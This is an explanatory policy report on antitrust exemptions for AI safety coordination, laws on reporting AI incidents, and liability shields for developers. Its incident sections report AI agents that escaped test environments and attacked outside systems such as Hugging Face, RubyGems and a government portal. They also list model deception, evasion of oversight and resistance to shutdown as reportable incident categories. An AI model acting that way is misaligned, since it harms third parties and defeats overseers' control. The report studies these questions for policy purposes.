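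The same condition could deny protection to an honest developer. Suppose Alder gives up a launch it was ready for, but a sales manager writes in an email that the wait will let her team finish a product for banks. The plaintiffs would present that email as evidence of a second purpose. Nobody can say in advance how much commercial benefit is "insubstantial", so a court would have to decide, with $30 million at stake for Alder. A company whose managers avoided writing such things down would have an easier case.

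Dates would help here, as they did with executives' trading plans. The notice could state each developer's planned launch date and include records made before the companies first discussed the danger. The agencies would then see that Alder was giving up nothing.

"Good faith" is even less certain because the amendment does not define it. An agency under new leadership could decide in 2029 that the 2027 delay was unreasonable. Alder and Birch could then lose a protection they had already relied on. The amendment does not specify what evidence the agency would need or whether a court could overrule its finding.

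### From amendment to stand-alone bill

Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, offered the amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. The House Rules Committee received more than 1,200 amendments and did not choose theirs for a House vote. The committee's page, *H.R. 8800* (2026), still lists it as "Submitted". The House passed the defense bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

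On July 23 Latta introduced a revised version as a separate bill with eight co-sponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a companion bill the same day. The House bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), listed no further action as of August. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

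The Senate text, in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), changes several of the clauses that matter most to Alder and Birch:

| Subject | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects in a delay | Exchanges made to coordinate the delay | Coordination and agreements to delay |
| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
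| Test of exclusive purpose | How the companies use the information | What the action as a whole is for |
| Effect of an agency's finding of bad faith | The companies lose the exemption | No such clause |
| When the exemption does not block an injunction | Either agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | The companies cannot prove their defense, or the Attorney General shows that their actions are likely to increase overall risk |

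These changes improve the safe harbor for honest developers, because an official can no longer remove their defense against customers' lawsuits just by finding bad faith. They also make it harder for Alder to disguise a convenient delay, because a court would examine the purpose of the delay itself.

The test of overall risk is a sensible addition. A delay by careful companies could increase danger if it sends their customers to a careless one or gives foreign developers time to catch up. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that the American lead had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to only four to six, according to Just Security. A 60-day pause in development could use up a third to a half of the remaining lead. A pause in release alone would probably reduce the lead less, because foreign developers could not distill the unreleased models.

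The sponsors present the bill mainly as a response to distillation. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters.

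Their summary overstates two of the safeguards. They write that boycotts and market allocation remain illegal, but the bill's explicit ban, like the amendment's, covers only information exchange. They also mention advance notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and other limits on AI, so two developers could run a joint testing program for years without telling the government.

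Neither version has a sunset clause or a maximum length for a delay. They also don't require anyone to tell the public about a delay after it ends, so customers might never learn why a product arrived late.

### Lighter instruments

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and broadened in 1993, offers partial protection in return for notice. Companies that form a joint research venture can notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff generally recovers actual damages instead of triple damages. If they lost, Alder and Birch would owe $10 million instead of $30 million, plus interest and legal costs.

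But they probably could not use the act for their delay, because it excludes most agreements that restrict how members market their own products. Just Security says the act seldom suits information exchange either, since researchers who spot an urgent danger rarely have a formal contract with their counterparts at other companies. This objection is weaker for routine work, where several developers could sign one agreement to build and run shared tests, file one notice, and exchange results under that agreement for years. The government would also publish the venture's members and aims, which neither version of Latta's proposal requires.

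A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, according to Just Security, so Alder and Birch's 60 days could run out before they got an answer. But developers could request a letter now for a standing procedure that sets out who may exchange results, in what form and with which lawyers present. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs or states, and the department could later change its position.

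Developers could instead report dangerous results to a government body, which would warn the others. The Danish concrete scheme shows that a government intermediary is not enough by itself, so the body would have to remove details that reveal a company's launch plans. Officials could also ask each developer separately to wait. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without needing an agreement with a rival. Officials could also ask Cedar to wait, a request that Alder and Birch cannot safely make themselves. Developers would depend on the officials' judgment, and any side agreement among them would still carry antitrust risk.

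### What developers share without a statute

The Frontier Model Forum has organized several efforts for its members to share information. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and that they had not yet talked about stopping it.

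Developers also share safety information by publishing it. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed distillation campaigns against their models. Publication carries less antitrust risk than a private exchange because customers and other developers can read the same information, but developers can't safely publish details that would help an attacker.

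These examples support the view that developers don't need an exemption to exchange most safety information. The Just Security article, whose writers advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute, accepts that some sharing is presumably legal already. It adds that the 2015 sharing act may not have changed much about what antitrust law permitted, and it cites no lawsuit or investigation over safety sharing among AI developers. The antitrust agencies had already said in 2014 that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information.

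Antitrust may also be a convenient explanation for developers that keep their results secret for other reasons, since they can blame their lawyers without consequence. The authors call antitrust a central obstacle but admit that competition and personal rivalries may play a part. Much of their evidence comes from developers' own requests for government action and from employees' off-the-record accounts of what company lawyers told them.

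Supporters of antitrust protection can reply that company lawyers respond to the risk of a lawsuit, even one they expect to win. Agency guidance would not stop customers or states from suing, and the agencies have issued none for AI safety since they withdrew their general guidelines in 2024. Guidance would still be a useful test, because if the agencies said clearly that developers may discuss how to counter distillation and the Forum's members still did not discuss it, fear of the agencies could not be the main reason.

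Guidance is not enough for coordinated delays, because only Congress could protect Alder and Birch from their customers' $30 million claim. But customers also lose most if Congress protects the wrong delays, so an exemption for delays needs stricter conditions than one for exchanging test results. For example, a fixed maximum length would stop Alder and Birch from extending their 60-day delay each time one of them fell behind schedule.

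## Protection for AI developers that report incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but it and other developers were much slower to disclose several similar episodes, and governments began looking for ways to get earlier reports. A developer that reports such an incident takes a bigger legal risk than one that warns its rivals about a danger, because it is telling officials that its own product has already attacked someone, and the officials or the victim might use the report against it.

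### Late disclosures in 2026

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the Australian and Google cases in the table below. The RubyGems case comes from *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. The visa applications come from *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

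| Incident | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|
| In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages | OpenAI did not report it to the European Union's AI Office |
| In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics | OpenAI waited a month after discovering it, then emailed a general public inbox |
| In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI told the AI Office, published a report and allowed an outside investigation |
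| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
| An Anthropic test model submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 in August | Anthropic told the department on October 8 |

*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some other episodes became known only because independent researchers found them first.

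These delays don't show that developers were afraid of liability. OpenAI apologized to Australia and said it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished its own investigation. That explanation is about procedure, but a company whose lawyers had told it to wait would be unlikely to say so publicly. The legal risk may also have been small. Fischer and Presta point out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access, and probably nobody at these companies intended an attack. Still, Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, describes a "whirlwind" of regulatory activity since July, with lawsuits and investigations that are hard to track. If a developer delayed because it was embarrassed or disorganized, a reporting deadline would help more than legal protection.

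### Aviation's promise to pilots

LawAI suggests that the EU could protect developers from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation does. The American aviation reporting system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

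Since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected reports of near misses and mistakes on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes their names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who has broken a rule can escape the penalty on these conditions:

- The pilot reports to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.
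- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

Suppose a pilot drifts from her assigned altitude on June 1 and files a report on June 8. Radar records show the error, and the FAA would normally suspend her license for 60 days. The FAA may not use her report as evidence against her, so it has to prove the violation from the radar records. It can still find that she broke the rule, and the finding stays on her record, but it waives the suspension because she filed the report. If she makes the same mistake three years later, that finding rules out a second waiver.

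This promise binds the FAA but not a pilot's employer. Starting in the 1990s, many airlines set up their own reporting programs under agreements with the FAA and, usually, the pilots' union. A committee with a member from each party reviewed the reports and decided on corrective action, such as retraining. Between about 2006 and 2008, the pilots' programs at Delta, Comair and American lapsed, largely because unions and managers could not agree on when an airline could discipline a pilot who had filed a report. Delta and American later revived theirs.

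Comparing the number of reports before, during and after these lapses would be a good test of whether protection increases reporting. Outsiders cannot readily make that comparison, because airlines hold the reports and federal rules shield them from public release. Even with the data, pilots could still report to NASA during a lapse, so a fall in an airline's own count might mean only that they were reporting there instead.

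The FAA's separate program for airlines that disclose their own violations is a closer match for AI developers. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports before the FAA finds out, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It then flew them on another 1,451 flights, according to the FAA, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. A year later the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The requirement to stop the violation at once failed to protect passengers because nobody enforced it in time.

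Two features of the pilots' system would not carry over easily to AI. Removing a name hides one pilot among many thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, so the details of an unusual incident may identify the one responsible. The system also protects mainly individuals. A promise to an AI company would not stop it from firing an engineer who reported something it wanted to hide, just as the FAA's promise could not settle disputes over discipline at the airlines.

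### The EU duty and its gaps

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. According to LawAI, the duty's main weakness comes from its definition of a serious incident. Legislators wrote that definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

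An incident counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to property is the only category that could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face, and LawAI thinks "property" here probably means physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. The European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed both say that serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI still finds the broader reading persuasive because the duty exists to tell regulators about dangers that only the developer can see.

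Another difficulty is the act's scope, which covers models that a developer has placed on the EU market. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI concludes that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the act and meant the report had to cover the internal model too. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model, it could have argued that it had nothing to report.

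EU officials may use a report against the developer that files it. Under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing and does not in itself lead to a fine, but the AI Office can still investigate what it reads. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Other developers may respond by writing fuller reports, or by reading the definition of a reportable incident narrowly and not reporting at all. The AI Office can also share some of the information with American regulators, who would not be bound by an EU promise of leniency.

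LawAI suggests two remedies. The stronger is a safe harbor that protects developers from sanctions when they report incidents. The milder is guidance that the AI Office will treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring them. The requirement to report all incidents makes the milder remedy hard to apply, because the office can't know about the ones a developer left out.

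### California's law

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta write that none of the escapes so far has clearly met that definition.

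According to LawAI, three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm. Theft of a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer can honestly doubt whether an incident meets that test. The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. The developer need not update it.

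SB 53 does not appear to stop the state from using a report against the developer that filed it. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can see the reports and share them with the federal government, but the state may not pass them to other developers whose models could have the same flaw. This is a poor combination because a developer takes a legal risk by reporting, and its rivals learn nothing from the report until the state publishes an annual summary.

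California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a better definition of a reportable incident. LawAI wants the definition to list events that anyone can recognize, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would also extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and smaller models will probably overtake today's best. State officials would be able to add new categories of incident without waiting for the legislature. These changes would help keep the rules from going out of date, but they would also produce many more reports, which makes it more important to settle how the state can use them.

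### Moran's bill

No federal law clearly requires developers to report these incidents. The Trump administration's framework for advanced models, which it showed to companies in August, contained no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a duty to report and strong protection for the reports.

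The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Moran, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce decide which developers and models to cover. A covered developer would have seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has happened. Reportable incidents would include signs that a model is evading human oversight or resisting shutdown, credible attempts to steal a model, capabilities that could seriously help someone build weapons or attack infrastructure, and near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious. Developers would not have to report bad behavior they deliberately provoked in a test, unless the model would probably behave the same way in ordinary use.

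The bill would keep reports out of evidence in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer. The same protection covers material that the developer created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill has three exceptions:

- Agencies may use the information to respond to or prevent a danger to national security or public safety.
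- The Commerce Department may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- The developer remains liable for the incident if someone can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

Because of the third exception, Moran's bill protects only the act of reporting, much like the 2015 sharing act. If the bill had applied to the Australian breach, Australian officials could have used their own server records in an American court, but not OpenAI's report to the Commerce Department.

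The ban on using reports "to regulate" goes too far. If a developer reported that its model had resisted shutdown, the department could act on the immediate danger under the first exception. It is less clear whether the department could require that developer to test its next model for the same problem, because the developer could argue that this was regulation based on its report. Congress could let agencies use reports to write general safety rules while still barring them from using a report to punish past conduct.

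| Rule | Status | Deadline | May officials use the report against the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Without undue delay | Yes, though it is not an admission of wrongdoing |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Apparently yes |
| Moran's bill | Proposed | 7 days, sooner for imminent danger | No, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger |

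### The White House task force, October to December

President Trump's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, began with threats. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that notifying the government and fixing the problem were national security obligations for all AI companies, not voluntary steps. According to Aydogan, the statement named no penalty. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that within days the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan also reported that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. Emil Michael, a senior defense official, took charge of building a reporting system for developers.

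By November the task force was also discussing legal relief, but accounts of its November 12 meeting disagree about who would get it. According to Constantin, who cites Reuters, Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and the group separately discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), based on the same Reuters report, also separates the two topics and adds that the group had not adopted any rule or new protection. But Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by a software company, said that the task force had advised agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months. The two accounts based on Reuters are more reliable,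 and they connect legal relief only with operators of critical infrastructure.

A White House memo of December 7 tells agencies to "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity incidents and to encourage companies to share information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, said the memo was for operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors" (The News International, 2026, *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information*). The phrase "other sectors" is broad enough to include AI developers.

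The memo concerns cybersecurity, however, so the kind of incident matters more than the kind of company. If hackers break into an AI developer's network, the developer has a good claim to any relief that follows. Its claim is weaker if its own agent breaks into someone else's network, because the developer is then the source of the attack. If a model deceives its testers without breaking into anything, the memo probably doesn't apply.

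It is also unclear what the 12 months are for. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, describes them as the time agencies have to encourage sharing and propose ways to ease liability, while The News International calls the memo a temporary fix that covers the next year. On the first reading, a company that reports in January 2027 may have no protection yet, because its regulator is still reviewing the rules. The memo is therefore more a promise of future safe harbors than a safe harbor itself, and the agencies' decisions will not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

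The December memo is also hard to reconcile with the October warning, because the memo protects voluntary reports and the task force had told AI developers that reporting was mandatory. A developer could argue that the October warning created no legal duty, so its report was voluntary. The administration could avoid this dispute by saying that developers that meet Michael's reporting standards will qualify for the same relief.

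### Testing the conditions

A short reporting deadline works only if the first report can be incomplete. A developer that waits for a full explanation can easily take a month, as OpenAI's apology to Australia suggests. Moran's bill handles this well by accepting early reports with missing facts and requiring updates later.

The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. Suppose monitoring software flags an agent's behavior on August 3, an engineer reads the alert on August 10, and the company's lawyers confirm a breach on August 20. A seven-day deadline could fall on August 10, 17 or 27, depending on which event starts it. Starting from the alert would be the easiest to check, but it would give developers a reason to monitor less. LawAI proposes a separate duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a developer can't avoid the deadline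 by not looking for them.

**Completeness.** Officials reading a report cannot see what the developer left out. But if a developer lost its protection for any omission, its lawyers would want weeks to check every detail before reporting. A better rule would require the developer to report whichever facts on a fixed list it knows at the time, and remove protection only if it knowingly left something out. LawAI would also have developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years so that investigators could check the report later.

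**Remediation.** The December memo leaves companies responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. For AI, it helps to distinguish stopping the danger from fixing its cause. Cutting an agent off from the internet takes minutes and leaves a timestamped record. Retraining a model so that it no longer tries to escape may take months, and nobody may be able to prove that it worked. A safe harbor could require companies to stop the danger within a day and write a plan for fixing its cause. The Southwest case shows that someone also has to check that the danger has stopped.

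Aviation's five-year rule on repeat events suits a pilot, who may never break another rule, but it would suit a frontier developer badly. OpenAI had at least three incidents between May and July 2026, so reporting the first would have used up its protection and left the other two unprotected. A better rule would deny protection only when an incident has the same cause as one the developer had already reported and promised to fix.

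Moran's bill would make such a rule hard to apply in court. The developer's first report would be the best evidence that it knew about the weakness, but a victim of the second incident could not use it. Congress could allow the report as evidence for that one purpose. Developers might then describe causes more vaguely in their first reports, but they would also have a stronger reason to make the repairs they promised.

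**Recklessness and concealment.** The aviation condition that a violation must be inadvertent would exclude few AI developers, because a developer can nearly always say that it didn't intend its agent to attack anyone. The useful test is whether the developer knew that its precautions were inadequate and ran the agent anyway. This test is a standard rather than a fixed rule, and a court would need internal records to apply it. Concealment is easier to define. A developer could lose its protection immediately for deleting logs or giving officials a false date of discovery.

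The more a safe harbor protects, the more exclusions it needs. If reporting cancelled the penalty for the incident, as it does for pilots, lawmakers would have to exclude reckless developers to stop them from escaping punishment by reporting. Moran's bill doesn't exclude reckless developers, but it has less need to, because they stay liable for whatever others can prove independently.

### Reporting too much, or only just in time

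A developer can defeat the purpose of a reporting rule by reporting everything. Dempsey cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents, most of them presumably minor, across the leading AI companies. Suppose one developer files 10,000 reports a month and ten of them are serious. If ten officials each read 25 a day, they need 40 working days to read them all, and the next month's reports arrive halfway through. Pilots also file reports with NASA to protect themselves whenever they think they may have broken a rule, but NASA's purpose is to collect and study such reports, whereas a backlog could delay a regulator that has to deal with a dangerous model.

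Moran's bill may encourage developers to present internal investigations as preparation for a report, to keep them away from people who might sue. The bill limits this tactic by protecting only material created for the "sole purpose" of reporting. But if engineers also use the investigation to repair the system, it has a second purpose and may lose its protection, so a cautious lawyer might tell the developer to write two documents or keep the first one from the engineers. It would be simpler to protect only the report and leave investigations to the ordinary rules on lawyers' confidential advice.

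To keep minor incidents from obscuring serious ones, regulators could require a separate report for each event on a short list, such as an attack on an outside system. Developers could report everything else as monthly totals by category. A developer that included a listed event in the totals would lose protection for it. LawAI's observable categories would make that rule workable, because officials could check whether an outside system had been attacked without judging how much the risk of catastrophe had grown.

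The opposite tactic is to stay silent until discovery is near. A developer that thinks it has a 10% chance of being found out may say nothing, then file a report when a journalist calls. The FAA's program for airlines addresses this by requiring them to report a violation before the agency learns of it. But an AI developer often can't tell what officials already know, and if it suspects it is too late to qualify, it has no reason to report.

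Moran's exception for independent evidence handles last-minute reports better because no one has to work out the developer's motives. If a journalist already has the logs, a hurried report doesn't keep them out of court. The developer can also be fined up to $2 million under the bill for each day of a continuing violation, so a developer that reported 30 days after learning of an incident would be 23 days late and could owe up to $46 million. The department could use the report itself to prove that the developer reported late. This gives a late developer some reason to lie about when it learned of the incident, but also a reason to report without further delay.

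### Whether a duty makes protection unnecessary

Congress can order companies to report incidents without offering them anything in return, and punish them if they don't, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination under American law. A supporter of mandatory reporting could add that protection takes evidence away from victims, and that Moran's version could also stop a regulator from acting on what it learns.

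The European experience shows that a duty to report is not enough by itself. The AI Act already required incident reports when OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, but OpenAI did not file one. It may have believed in good faith that the incident fell outside the definition. Any definition will leave some cases in doubt, and a developer that expects its report to be used against it will tend not to report them. Protection matters most in these cases. When an incident clearly qualifies, the threat of a daily penalty probably does more than protection to encourage reporting.

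Protection can also affect what a report contains. A developer can satisfy SB 53's reporting requirement with a few plain sentences, and its lawyers have good reason not to add more if the attorney general may use the extra detail against it. Officials who want to know why the safeguards failed need the developer to disclose its own mistakes, which is hard to compel because the officials don't know what to ask for.

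A developer can be penalized for not reporting an incident only if someone finds out about it, and outside auditors could make that more likely. On December 3, the Trump AI task force and AI company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for the companies to hire external safety auditors under a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If the auditors can inspect incident logs, a developer will find it harder to leave an attack out of its reports. But an auditor that has to tell the government about everything it finds may get less cooperation from the engineers it interviews. The task force and the companies would have to decide whether auditors report missing incidents themselves or first give the developer a few days to do so.

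## Liability shields for AI developers that publish safety plans

Moran's bill would leave a developer liable for the incident it reports. Some lawmakers have gone further and proposed shielding a developer from liability for the harm itself if the developer took certain steps beforehand. The most generous proposal, Illinois Senate Bill 3444, would have protected developers whose models contributed to mass deaths, mainly in return for publishing a safety plan.

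### The terms of SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on February 4, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. A "critical harm" is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something, with no meaningful human involvement, that would be a crime if a person did it.

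A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report at release, summarizing its risk assessments and what it did about the risks it found.

Most lawsuits over accidents allege carelessness. Recklessness is much harder to prove, because the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The bill would therefore have removed the claim that victims of a catastrophe had the best chance of winning.

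The publication conditions required little. The protocol had to summarize the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security only at a high level. It had to state "whether and how" the developer would use outside testers, so a developer could comply by stating that it would use none. It also had to describe how the developer would monitor for harm after release, but the developer only had to follow the protocol before release to qualify for the shield. A developer that cut its monitoring team a week after release could have kept its protection unless a court found the cut reckless. For a new model, a developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way.

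The shield also applied only to the largest disasters. The victims' families could sue under ordinary law if a careless developer's model killed 99 people and did little other damage, but not if it killed 100. This would give the developer's lawyers a reason to argue that the disaster was bigger than the plaintiffs claimed.

A developer that had written a similar protocol could also qualify in either of two other ways. It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI had already signed. Or it could make an agreement letting a federal agency study and evaluate its models and publish information about evaluations of the released ones. The agency did not have to conclude that a model was safe. Either way, the developer counted as having "complied with subsection (a)", the part of the bill that also excluded reckless developers. Read literally,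 this might have protected even a reckless developer, though a court would probably have treated only the publication conditions as met.

Finally, the act would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for developers of frontier models. The bill did not define what counted as overlapping, so a federal rule that only required safety plans might have ended the shield without replacing it.

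### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill with stricter duties. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault usually doesn't matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

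In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that it did not support the bill's liability safe harbor. It said it had backed the bill because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people took its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the testimony and a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. OpenAI's explanation is hard to accept in full, since the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and the safety documents were conditions for receiving it.

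The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action that BillTrack50 (2026) lists. Senators could still revive it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, but this seems unlikely now that OpenAI has disowned the shield.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk, the kind of plan that SB 3444 would have rewarded with immunity. It also requires yearly audits, which *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes as independent reviews of the companies' safety practices.

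### Protection for documents, tests and certificates

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a narrower federal shield, the RISE Act. It covers errors that an AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The US Senate's *S. 2081* (2025) requires the developer to publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data, tests, uses and limits. The developer may remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety from the model specification, and must give a written reason for each removal. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures.

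These conditions are better than those in SB 3444 because the people who receive the documents can act on them. A doctor who knows that a product misreads children's X-rays can stop using it for children. The model card must also be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so the condition gets stricter if the industry improves and looser if the whole industry becomes less careful.

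A developer loses the RISE Act's immunity if it acts recklessly or commits willful misconduct. It must update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update causes. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, but Congress had not enacted it by its proposed effective date of December 1, 2025.

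Texas already has a law that protects developers, but much more narrowly. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. A defendant is not liable under the act if it discovers the violation through testing, including red teaming. It is also protected if it finds the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's federal risk framework for generative AI or a similar recognized framework. Other states have also proposed safe harbors for following NIST's framework, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

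The Texas defenses reward a developer for looking for problems, which SB 3444 did not. But as worded, they do not require the developer to fix the problems it finds. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, which partly makes up for this. None of these defenses stops an injured person from suing for negligence.

Under California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers' models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this general approach the "carrot". Its "net" is a no-fault compensation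 fund, which would pay victims without deciding who was to blame.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed outside assessment without a liability shield for developers. His *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill dated July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would examine the developer's safety framework, its governance and how it monitored and reduced risks, including risks from models used only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

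The assessor must judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A favorable report does not certify that a model is safe, because an assessor could accept a small chance of disaster if it expected the model to do enough good.

Passing an assessment would not change the developer's liability. The bill gives developers no immunity, and it leaves states free to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, including negligence law. A favorable report might help persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, while an unfavorable one could do the opposite, especially if the developer had ignored the recommended fixes.

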